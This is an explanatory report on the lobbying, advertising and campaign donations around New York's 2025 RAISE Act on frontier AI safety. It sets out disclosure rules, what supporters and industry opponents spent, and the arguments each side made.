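# Advocacy spending behind New York's RAISE Act, 2025

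## What was the RAISE Act, and which records show the money around it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The Legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, on condition that the Legislature rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53, California's law on the same subject. In the months between, AI-safety advocates and technology companies both spent money to sway Hochul. No single public record shows the total. The known figures come from lobbying reports, state and federal campaign finance reports, and the advertising archives of Google and Meta, and some spending appears in more than one of these sources.

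The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A smaller model trained on the outputs of a frontier model also counted if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. A developer that had spent over $100 million training such models had to write and publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill also barred the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model acting criminally with no meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million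 for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), the bill would likely apply to a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

Gounardes introduced the bill on March 27, 2025 and amended it twice in June. By the time of the vote, it no longer required outside audits of the safety plans or protection for employees who flag risks. Bores said that existing labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The Senate passed the bill 58–1, with Senator Jeremy Cooney against, according to the transcript of the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). Gounardes was the only senator who spoke on it. In a statement the same day, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he noted that many AI companies had voluntarily promised safety plans but that no law yet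 held them to those promises. The Assembly also passed the bill that day.

### Six months, one decision-maker

A New York bill can reach the governor months after it passes. The state constitution sets no deadline for sending it. Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the Legislature is out of session. According to MultiState, legislative rules set a deadline for sending bills that pass the Assembly first. When the Senate acts first, as it did with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can ask the Legislature to hold the bill, and by long custom the Legislature waits until the governor requests it. Controversial bills can wait until the end of the year. In June 2023, for example, lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements, and Hochul requested it on December 22 and vetoed it.

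The RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, 2025, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), 180 days after it passed. She had ten days to act, not counting Sunday, so the deadline was December 20. She signed it on December 19, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025).

The wait leaves room for bargaining over the text, because a New York governor has an option besides signing and vetoing. It works like this:

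1. The governor's office sends back a redline, a marked-up draft of the changes it wants before signing.
2. The governor's staff, the sponsors and the legislative leaders negotiate over that draft.
3. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill exactly as the Legislature passed it.
4. The Legislature then enacts the agreed changes as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment.

Chapter amendments can make technical changes to a bill or gut it. The RAISE Act's follow-up bill, posted on the New York State Senate's website, rewrites the article that the original bill added to the General Business Law. No law obliges the Legislature to pass the amendments it has agreed to, though MultiState notes that no legislature has yet reneged. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any earlier governor, on roughly one in seven bills.

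This procedure strongly affected where money could be useful. After a 58–1 vote, lobbying individual senators could achieve little. Hochul controlled the timing and the veto, and could set terms for signing. A weaker text might serve opponents nearly as well as a veto and would be easier for a governor to grant. Supporters could get the signature and still lose the provisions they cared about most. Hochul was also preparing to run for re-election in 2026 and could take campaign donations the whole time. While the bill was pending, California enacted SB 53, which gave the negotiators a finished text to copy from.

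More companies began lobbying in New York after the vote. Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), which tracked the industry through the state's lobbying filings.

### What a lobbying filing contains

Those filings go to New York's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government. The state's definition of lobbying includes attempts to get a governor to approve or reject a bill, so work done between June and December counts. Advertising can also count if it takes a position on a bill and urges people to contact an official about it. An ad that criticises the bill without urging people to act can fall outside the definition.

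A lobbyist who expects to earn or spend more than $5,000 in a year must register and renew every two years. Registered lobbyists report every two months. Their clients, who numbered more than 4,400 at the end of 2025, report every six months, according to *Written Testimony of Sanford N. Berland* (Berland, 2026), a budget statement by the commission's executive director. A group that lobbies New York City officials must report that work to both the city and the state once it passes a separate $5,000 city threshold, according to a guide for nonprofits by Alliance for Justice (2022).

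Lobbying spending in New York reached a record $384.8 million in 2025, according to Mann (2026), *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year*. The total covers lobbying of both state and local government. *Lobbying spending hits another record* (2026) reports that it was up slightly from $382.1 million in 2024 and that gambling and housing interests drove much of it. The average across 4,400 clients was about $87,000. A campaign over one AI bill could be very large for its subject and still be too small to notice in that total.

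Lobbyists and their clients report these numbers themselves, and the two sides of a contract do not always report the same amount. For 2025 the commission found $23.47 million in mismatches between what lobbyists said they earned and what clients said they paid, about 6% of the statewide total. It resolved more than 92% of the differences and also found unreported expenses and unregistered lobbyists. Berland told legislators that the commission had cleared its backlog of filings but could not afford to fill a post for an additional auditor. The filings are therefore decent evidence of what a client paid a lobbyist, though they contain some errors that nobody has caught.

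Lobbying reports are poor evidence of what anyone spent on the RAISE Act, because they do not break spending down by bill. A lobbyist's report gives pay and expenses for a two-month period and lists the bills and subjects involved, but the lobbyist does not have to divide the money among them.

An invented filing, with real bills in it, shows the difficulty. Suppose a technology company pays a lobbying firm $15,000 a month. The firm's report for July and August 2025 shows $30,000 in compensation and lists four bills:

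- the RAISE Act (S6953/A6453)
- a ban on algorithms that help landlords coordinate rents (S7882/A1417)
- transparency rules for state agencies' use of AI (S7599/A8295)
- a disclosure rule for advertisements with computer-generated performers (S8420/A8887)

The filing shows that the company spent $30,000 on lobbying that included the RAISE Act, but not how much of that was for the RAISE Act itself. The amount could be almost nothing, if the firm made one phone call about the bill, or nearly all of the $30,000. Dividing the total equally among the four bills gives $7,500, but that is a guess about how the firm used its time. The dates don't help, since the Legislature had passed all four bills in June and all four were awaiting Hochul's decision that summer.

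The client's own report for July to December would show $90,000 paid to the same firm. That total already includes the $30,000, so adding the lobbyist's reports to the client's would count the money twice.

### When a group must name its funders

A lobbying filing lists the client, but the client may be an association or nonprofit that spends other people's money. The rules on multi-party lobbying in *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 19 § 943.9* partly address this by requiring reports to name both the contractual client, which hires the lobbyist, and the beneficial client, on whose behalf the lobbyist works.

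Naming the donors behind a client is a separate duty, and it has two tests. Under the state's Legislative Law, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, an organisation that lobbies on its own behalf must disclose its funders only if:

- it spent more than $15,000 on reportable lobbying in the calendar year or the previous twelve months, and
- lobbying in New York made up at least 3% of its total spending in the same period.

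It must then name each source that gave more than $2,500 toward the lobbying and list the amounts. A 2016 law lowered the thresholds from $50,000 and $5,000, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*.

The 3% test favours big national organisations. A group with a $10 million budget could spend $250,000 lobbying in Albany, or 2.5% of its spending, without naming its donors. A local group that spent $20,000 of its $400,000 budget on lobbying would be at 5% and would have to list them.

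Some groups can avoid disclosing their funders, however much they spend. Charities with 501(c)(3) tax status are exempt, and advocacy groups with 501(c)(4) status can get an exemption if disclosure would expose their funders to threats or reprisals, according to the law firm Wiley's *Some New York Lobbyists and Clients Must Soon Disclose Sources*. But members of a structured coalition, which pools money to lobby, must be named in the funding disclosure if the other thresholds are met, according to the National Law Review. This rule could affect industry groups such as the American Innovators Network, which campaigned against the RAISE Act with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

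Funders' names also become public late. Clients disclose them in semi-annual reports under the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, and the report for the second half of a year is due in mid-January. The name of a donor who paid for lobbying in the autumn of 2025 would therefore appear about a month after Hochul signed the act.

### Campaign donations, super PACs and online ads

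Hochul's campaign committee reports its donations to the State Board of Elections. It must itemise contributions above $99, with the donor's name and address, the date and the amount. In a year when its candidate is not on the ballot, a committee reports only in January and July. Hochul was not on the ballot in 2025, so donations from mid-July onward, when the bill's fate was undecided, became public only in January 2026.

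State law caps these direct contributions. An individual could give Hochul $9,000 for the primary and $9,000 for the general election, or $18,000 in all. A corporation could give $5,000 in a calendar year across all its political giving in the state. But Campbell (2026) reported in *Legal 'loophole' helps NY Gov. Kathy Hochul, Bruce Blakeman raise millions* that candidates for governor can in practice take far more than the nominal $9,000 from a donor.

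The bigger gap is that contribution reports do not record donors' motives, including which bill they care about. To call someone a safety-linked donor or a technology donor, a researcher has to match the name to a job or affiliation found elsewhere, and even a correct match does not show why the person gave. Many people who work in technology give to governors for reasons unrelated to AI.

Federal records are relevant to this state bill because Bores entered a race for Congress in October 2025. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, tell the Federal Election Commission what they spend and who gave them more than $200 in a year. In a year without regular federal elections they can report twice a year instead of monthly, so a super PAC formed in August 2025 could wait until the end of January 2026 to name its first donors.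 Spending for or against a federal candidate becomes public faster, within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000 and sooner just before an election. If a donor is a nonprofit or a shell company, the report names that entity but not the people behind it. Advertising about a state bill may appear only as a payment to a media firm.

The ad libraries of Google and Meta help with that last problem, since they show the ads themselves. Each company's own policy on political advertising determines which ads are included, with no minimum spend. Both libraries update continuously, so they were one of the few ways to watch the campaign while Hochul was still deciding. They give spending on individual ads as a range. Google's archive of US political ads covers those featuring candidates, officeholders, parties or ballot measures, so an ad that attacked the RAISE Act without naming a politician could be missing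 from it. Meta's also includes ads about social issues, though it relies heavily on advertisers to declare them. Neither covers mail, or television and online ads that other companies sell. A Facebook ad telling New Yorkers to call Hochul could appear both in Meta's library and as an expense in a lobbying filing, but nothing in either record links the two entries.

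## What did supporters of the bill spend, and on what?

The largest sum with a known link to the bill's supporters went to Governor Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser on October 3, 2025, that raised nearly $250,000 for her while she could still sign, veto or rewrite his bill. Most of the supporters' other known work cost little and consisted of letters, a petition and appeals to phone the governor. How much they paid lobbyists in Albany, if anything, is unknown because the evidence for this report does not include their filings with the state's lobbying commission.

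### The groups behind the bill

Encode, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI laws, says on its website that it "helped pass" the RAISE Act, but gives no details of its work in New York. It makes a stronger claim about California, where it formally sponsored SB 53. Its 2026 staff list has ten people, in Washington, California and Boston. None are in New York, though staff could have travelled or the group could have hired someone in Albany.

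Encode publishes a list of its funders, without amounts. They include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on catastrophic risks from AI, and more general donors such as the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. The policy allows gifts from other employees of those companies. No evidence links any particular grant to New York.

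Encode also lobbies Congress, but that spending does not belong in a total for the RAISE Act. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, an unofficial compilation, lists $90,000 across three federal filings and names a Washington lobbying firm, TheGroup DC. An Encode filing in the U.S. Senate's disclosure database concerns the annual defence authorisation bill, including a military research programme on AI reliability.

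The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for tighter rules on the largest technology companies, says it supported the bill throughout the year's session. It co-signed a coalition letter in November and organised a parents' letter in December with ParentsTogether, an advocacy group for families. It does not name its funders in its statements on the bill. In one email, the campaign group Ekō asked its members to sign a petition to Hochul and donate $3.

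The bill had other supporters. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, mentions AI safety groups, startups and venture capital firms but does not name them. Secure AI Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund all work on AI legislation, but it is unclear whether any of them paid for lobbying on the RAISE Act.

Public data should show part of what supporters spent and on what. Under the State of New York's *Client Semi-Annual Report* rules, a client must report once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $5,000 on state or local lobbying. A group that only wrote a few letters could stay below that threshold. Registered lobbyists must keep filing until their agreement with a client ends, even for periods in which they earn nothing and do no lobbying, according to the State of New York's *Lobbyist Bi-Monthly Reports*.

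A search by bill number would also return supporters and opponents together, because New York does not require lobbyists to disclose whether they support or oppose a bill, as Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) explains. Colorado, Montana, Nebraska and Wisconsin require this disclosure, and a bill before the New York Legislature in 2026 would add the requirement. For the RAISE Act, a researcher has to find each client's position in its letters or public statements and then look up its spending separately.

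### Letters, calls and a poll

While the bill was moving through the Legislature, 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about it (92%) were in favour, according to the San Francisco Public Press. This is consistent with the Senate's 58–1 vote. But the letter count is a weak measure of opinion, because organised groups write most such letters and one from a trade association can represent hundreds of companies. It is also a poor guide to supporters' resources, since a letter costs almost nothing to write.

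After the vote, supporters wrote to Hochul. The coalition letter of November 17 compared AI with social media, which the signers said had harmed young people while legislators left it unregulated for over a decade. On December 12, three days after the bill formally reached Hochul, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it without changes (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*). Most signed with a first name and an initial, and some said they had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media.

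The parents' letter, which the Tech Oversight Project published in full, somewhat overstated what the bill covered. It cited a model that encourages self-harm in minors as an example of a catastrophic failure that would block a release. The bill's ban applied only to "critical harm", on the scale of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a chatbot that harmed individual teenagers would not obviously have met that test. Child safety was probably easier to rally parents around than biological weapons, but it was mostly a different problem from the one Bores and Gounardes wrote the bill to address.

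Other efforts came in the last days. Two students, Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, argued in the Buffalo News on December 14 that AI companies should face rules just as students do, and the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) circulated the piece the next day. A volunteer's online appeal, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, tracked the bill's status day by day for readers who might phone the governor's office. None of the public records count volunteers' time as spending, though they might include paid staff time if a group passed the reporting threshold.

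Supporters also cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. The figure appears in the San Francisco Public Press and in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. Neither gives the poll's sponsor, sample size or question. Ekō's petition email used the same number but described it as support for the bill's goals. The difference matters because few people polled about a state AI bill will have heard of it, and most will be reacting to the pollster's summary. People might well say yes at that rate if asked whether AI companies should have safety plans, but they might be less sure after hearing the industry's case against the bill. Without the wording, the 84% is decent evidence that the general idea was popular, but poor evidence that people preferred this text to the one Hochul wanted.

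The same Transformer article reports backing from labour groups, startups, investors and AI experts including Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. So the bill had plenty of visible support that cost little. It still needed the signature of Governor Kathy Hochul, who was raising money at the time.

### The October 3 fundraiser

The fundraiser took place at a Manhattan restaurant and drew well-known AI experts and software engineers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which was summarising a report in The New York Times. Bores's co-host was Jack O'Donnell, a Buffalo-based lobbyist, according to LittleSis, a watchdog that tracks ties between wealthy donors and politicians. Both accounts rely on the same Times reporting, so neither confirms the other.

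California had enacted SB 53 days before the event, and the RAISE Act reached Hochul two months after it. Bores announced his campaign for Congress 17 days after the event. None of the accounts describes what anyone said there about the bill.

Individual gifts to Hochul are capped at $18,000, so raising nearly $250,000 takes around 14 donors giving the maximum, or more giving less. A super PAC can collect the same amount from one person. The bill's supporters had to find a group of donors each willing to write the governor a large cheque, most likely because of one bill.

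The coverage does not establish whether O'Donnell was involved in the fundraiser on behalf of a client. His firm, O'Donnell & Associates, sells lobbying services, and the fundraiser would look like an extension of that work if a client had an interest in the RAISE Act. Otherwise, he may have been helping Bores or maintaining his own standing with Hochul. The state's lobbying reports should list his clients, but neither LittleSis nor the San Francisco Public Press names one with a stake in the bill.

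No official record shows which donations came from the event. Candidates who join New York's public matching-funds programme must tell regulators the date, place and hosts of each fundraiser and which contributions came from it. Bragg and Garber (2026) reported in *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule* that Hochul declined to join for the 2026 race. Her campaign said the matching funds could go to other programmes that help New Yorkers. Her office has repeatedly refused requests for documents showing who hosts her fundraisers, although the state's advisory body on open records has said such information should be public.

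Matching gifts to the event by date would not settle the question either. Transparency USA, a website that republishes campaign finance data, lists a $5,000 gift to Hochul's committee dated October 3, the day of the event. The entry leaves the donor's employer and occupation blank and lists no event, and the donor has no known role in AI. The donor may have been at the restaurant or may have given that day for an unrelated reason.

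### Who the safety-linked donors were

LittleSis compiled the best available list of the donors from the report that Hochul's campaign filed in January 2026. The report covers July 12, 2025 to January 11, 2026, and shows more than $5.3 million in new donations. LittleSis looked up everyone who gave $5,000 or more and checked smaller donors against lists it had built in earlier elections. It counted $202,000 from 17 donors in what it calls the AI sector.

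The gifts it goes on to list, from 19 donors, add up to $220,000, which is $18,000 more than that total. Two names added by mistake can't explain the difference, because no two gifts on the list add up to $18,000. The itemised gifts are the better figure to use, since a reader can at least check the addition. The table sorts them by the donor affiliations that LittleSis gives.

| Donors on LittleSis's list | Number | Total |
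|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic employees | 3 | $46,000 |
| Former OpenAI employees not now at Anthropic | 2 | $36,000 |
| Staff of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work | 2 | $20,000 |
| People at AI safety, AI policy or effective-altruist organisations | 5 | $57,000 |
| Software engineers elsewhere who post on effective-altruist forums | 2 | $36,000 |
| **All safety-linked donors** | **14** | **$195,000** |
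| OpenAI policy executives | 2 | $10,000 |
| Two companies in AI or data centres, and one AI chief executive | 3 | $15,000 |
| **Everyone listed** | **19** | **$220,000** |

The safety-linked donors gave 89% of what LittleSis labels AI money, though a reader who saw only the label could easily mistake the whole sum for industry lobbying. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave $18,000. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, gave $10,000. The OpenAI executives, Chris Lehane and Ann O'Leary, gave $5,000 each but do not belong in the safety-linked group. They run global affairs and global policy at OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC against laws like this one.

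"Safety-linked" is a loose category. It includes effective altruists because their movement, which looks for the ways of giving that do the most good, has made AI risk one of its main causes. But the only link LittleSis gives for the two software engineers is that they post on the movement's forums. Without them, the total falls to $159,000 from 12 people. The true total could also be higher than $195,000. LittleSis thinks it missed some donors, because it found less money from the fundraiser than the Times reported, and its method would tend to miss first-time donors who gave less than $5,000.

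LittleSis also does not show that these 14 people gave at the fundraiser. It says that O'Donnell appears to have steered many of the technology donations, but its evidence is that he co-hosted the event. It also leaves out the dates of the gifts, which should be in Hochul's filing with the State Board of Elections. The dates matter because the reporting period began almost three months before October 3 and ran for 23 days after she signed the bill. A gift from January 2026 could not have been an attempt to influence her signature. The names and amounts here come from LittleSis and have not been compared with the Board's data. Most of the $195,000 is probably part of the $250,000, so adding the two would count that money twice.

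The January report also shows what Hochul's campaign received, which may differ from what it kept. Between June and September 2026, her campaign refunded donors a total of $2.6 million in 363 cases where they gave the same amounts to the state Democratic Party within three days. The party then transferred $10 million to her campaign, according to *Hochul campaign steered refunded donors to state Democratic Party* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the news site New York Focus. The refunded donors may or may not have included safety-linked donors.

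All the gifts from Anthropic's employees were personal. LittleSis lists no donation from the company, whose spending on lobbyists is separate. People in politics often overlooked this distinction. Newsday reported that during Bores's run for Congress, rivals called him a pawn in a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fourteen people with an interest in AI safety gave Hochul $195,000, about 3.7% of what she raised in the period. LittleSis could identify about $668,000 from real estate, $404,000 from finance and $181,000 from the gambling industry, which also wanted things from the state.

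### Were they buying access?

Safety advocates can be criticised for complaining about the industry's money while giving Governor Hochul large sums as their own bill awaited her decision, at an event run by the bill's sponsor and a professional lobbyist. LittleSis treats them much like any other sector that might be seeking favour. It mentions that Hochul raised more than $243,000 from Broadway producers, almost the same amount as at the October fundraiser, and then proposed another $150 million for a theatre tax credit. This sequence doesn't prove that the donations led to the proposal, but such patterns make people suspicious of donors with business before the state.

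Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that anonymous sources suggested Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to get as much as possible out of both sides, since its opponents also held fundraisers for her. The usual year-end backlog could also explain the delay. The volunteer who wrote the appeal to call Hochul counted 161 bills on her desk at midday on December 9. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

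Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who gave Hochul $7,000, has explained the thinking behind such gifts in unusual detail. Neyman's essay *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published on October 20, is about Bores's congressional race rather than Hochul, but its reasoning could apply to both. Neyman asked readers to give through a particular link so that Bores would know the money came from someone who cared about AI safety. Neyman thought the next-best political donations were ones that built relationships with sitting members of Congress. Neyman was openly recommending something close to what critics mean by access, in the belief that the cause justified it.

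The essay also advised AI safety workers with no recent history of giving to Democrats to donate either a lot or nothing. Donations are public and could hurt someone's chances of a job in the Trump administration, so a $250 gift would carry much of the risk of a large one for little benefit. This may help explain why the safety-linked gifts to Hochul were so large, though LittleSis's method would have picked out large gifts anyway.

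Supporters defended their spending as a response to pressure from a richer opponent. Neyman wrote that technology companies had spent heavily to stop the bill in the Legislature, with an implied threat to spend against lawmakers who helped it pass. In the Transformer article, published within a week of the fundraiser, Bores said that opponents who had lost the argument wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money", and that their spending had drowned out the debate. On this view, if donors had stayed out on principle, Hochul would have heard mostly from the other side.

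That is a reasonable case for giving, but it doesn't answer the objection about access. A governor who takes a donor's call is giving access whether the donor is worried about a catastrophe or about compliance costs. Motives do matter in judging the donors. A software engineer outside the AI industry gave $18,000 to support a governor who might sign the RAISE Act, and had no obvious way to profit from the bill. The three Anthropic employees are harder to judge, because the bill would have regulated both their employer and its competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the employees were acting out of concern about the technology or an interest in the company.

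## What did the technology industry spend, and on what?

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the industry's best-documented campaign against the RAISE Act. By early October 2025 it had committed about $370,000 to lobbying and online ads in New York, some of it aimed at other AI bills. Companies and trade associations also hired lobbyists, but the evidence gives only a rough upper limit on their spending. Accounts of the fight often mention much larger sums, such as $100 million for a super PAC and $27 million for Bores's race for Congress, but almost all of that spending came after Hochul signed the law.

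### Ads, texts and petitions

AIN says it speaks for "Little Tech", meaning startups and their investors. In June 2025, while legislators were still considering the RAISE Act, it started its New York campaign with a memo opposing that bill and two other AI bills. According to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*, AIN planned to put "north of six figures" into advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. That probably meant more than $100,000, although taken literally it means at least $1 million.

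In early October, Transformer found state disclosure records showing that AIN had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year. It also found that AIN had spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times from late June, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads, which appeared about 2 million times between the start of June and early August. These sums total roughly $367,000 to $380,000, though Transformer more cautiously reported "at least $300,000".

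The total could be too high. It includes the full value of each contract, but AIN would have paid less if it ended a contract early. Some of the lobbying and advertising concerned other bills. If a lobbying firm bought ads as part of its contract, the total counts those ads twice. The total could also be too low, because the ad figures stop in August and October and the campaign ran until December. AIN also advertised on X, which doesn't publish what advertisers spend. The reports that lobbying firms file with the state every two months should show what AIN actually paid them.

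One of AIN's contracts was with J Strategies, for "hyperlocal activation services". The firm was to recruit New Yorkers to "champion responsible AI" and build local support with petitions, social media posts and outreach. Some of the people recruited to AIN's side may well have disliked the bill already, but the number of letters they sent would depend partly on how much AIN spent.

Some of the Facebook ads from the American Innovators Network (AIN) came with a form letter to the governor's office. Its campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, asked visitors to demand a veto and to sign up for recurring text messages. In December, Dayen reported that AIN was sending New Yorkers blasts of texts against the bill. Transformer's figures do not include the cost of these texts.

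The AI Alliance, a nonprofit whose members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, began running its own ads on November 23, less than a month before the signing. The ads were titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, used Meta's ad library to put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and their possible audience at more than 2 million people. The Alliance had written to lawmakers in June, calling the bill "unworkable".

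The Alliance's members also include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State and Notre Dame, as well as the engineering schools at Penn and Yale. Field asked them whether they knew about the ads. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment before publication. Field's account doesn't show that any university approved or paid for the ads. The Alliance also does technical work, such as cataloguing trustworthy datasets, which seems a more likely reason for a university to join.

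### Which companies opposed the bill?

A company that lobbied on the RAISE Act did not necessarily oppose it, so public statements are a better guide to its position than lobbying filings. The trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress both asked Hochul for a veto. The California startup investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed lobbying for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

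Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, took a more mixed position, opposing the bill that passed but accepting some regulation of frontier models. Its June statement (Tech:NYC, 2025) called the RAISE Act and several other bills "well-intentioned" but warned that they would squander the state's lead in AI. By December its president, Julie Samuels, was calling California's law, SB 53, workable and urging New York to copy it, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025). Sources told Lapowsky that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

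When the bill passed, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not comment for TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Meta belonged to the AI Alliance, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a super PAC that attacked the bill. These ties make it likely that both companies disliked the bill, but they are not official company positions.

Anthropic had no official position on the RAISE Act in June. Its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was broad enough to put smaller companies at risk. Gounardes replied that this "misses the mark", because he had designed the bill not to apply to them. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York in July, Bloomberg Government reported, but counting its lobbying as for or against the bill would be a guess.

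### What companies paid lobbyists

No AI developer or technology trade association was among New York's ten biggest lobbying clients in 2025, according to the list Mann published. The tenth, a property developer, spent $1.8 million. Alphabet, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Tech:NYC, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each reported no more than that for all their state and local lobbying in New York. Their exact totals are available only client by client, in the state commission's database.

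The technology money near the top of the list went to causes other than the RAISE Act. Instacart spent $2 million, mostly over delivery fees, algorithmic pricing and drivers' pay. A group backed by Airbnb spent $2.3 million, mainly to loosen New York City's limits on short-term rentals.

The $1.8 million per company is the most each could have spent on the RAISE Act, and the actual amount was probably much lower. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). But the industry was also asking Hochul to veto a health-data bill and a bill requiring warnings on "addictive" social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had an obvious interest in the social media bill.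 AIN's contracts alone came to almost three times what the average client in New York spent on lobbying that year, though AIN was a long way from the top ten spenders.

### What the opponents argued

Nine signatories, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, made the fullest case against the bill in a joint letter to legislative leaders, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Their objections included the annual independent audits in an early version. The sponsors dropped the audits before the vote, so opponents had won a concession before the bill reached Hochul. Bores said the industry had refused to accept the audits, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

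Their broadest objection was that the bill punished developers for what other people did with their models. The letter compared this to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. The comparison is overstated, because the bill banned releasing a model only if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Bores answered that a company should not release a model if its own tests show such a risk. He compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which were the first to know that cigarettes cause cancer and kept denying it.

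Lobbyists also told Hochul that the release ban was vague. This objection was stronger, because much of the ban depended on the meaning of "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, who was not speaking for the industry, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though the same is true of many laws.

AIN focused on startups. It argued that a developer's training costs would add up over the company's life, so every startup would eventually cross the $100 million threshold. This was mostly wrong, because only spending on frontier models counted and most startups never train one. AIN also pointed out that the bill covered models costing as little as $5 million if a developer trained them on a larger model's outputs. But a startup that made one $5 million model would still have been about $95 million short of the threshold.

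AIN also argued that many developers already follow their own safety procedures, so the bill would only add bureaucracy. Bores told Transformer he wrote the bill because companies were not living up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. He said they were skipping safety checks and releasing models without publishing safety information. He believed a legal minimum would counter the strong commercial incentive to take shortcuts.

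Opponents also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws. NetChoice called for a national approach in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* and added that the bill might violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better but did not expect one soon. Gounardes said Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Samuels suggested that if New York copied California, the two states would create a national standard in practice. Bores thought California's law was only a good first step and that other states should build on it.

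Some of the sponsors' replies were about the investors rather than the bill. When AIN began its campaign, Bores attacked Andreessen Horowitz for hiring Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted over a death on the New York subway. Gounardes pointed out that some of the same technology investors had funded Donald Trump's campaign. More relevantly, Bores said he had shown two drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill and received some "very substantive" responses, while California venture capital groups had declined to engage with the text and then paid to defeat it.

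### Fundraisers for Hochul

Some opponents raised money for Hochul while she was deciding on the bill. According to Dayen, Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, both held fundraisers for her in the weeks before her redline. The San Francisco Public Press, summarising The New York Times, reported that she had travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Samuels. These accounts may describe the same event, and neither gives a date or an amount.

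Hochul's campaign filing for July 2025 to January 2026 gives only a rough idea of how much the industry spent. LittleSis identified $68,500 from ten technology donors outside what it calls the AI sector. They included two Google employees, Maria Shim and Kent Walker, who gave $9,000 each; Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who gave $7,500; and Meta, which gave $5,000 as a company. Another $25,000 came from OpenAI's two policy executives and other AI businesses, bringing the industry's total to $93,500, less than half of the $195,000 from safety-linked donors.

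That comparison may well understate the industry's donations. Dayen calls Conway a recent donor to Hochul, but LittleSis does not name him. He may have given less than $5,000 or at another time, or LittleSis may have classed him as a financier. Other technology investors could be missing from the total for the same reasons. LittleSis also doesn't connect any of the donations to the San Francisco trip.

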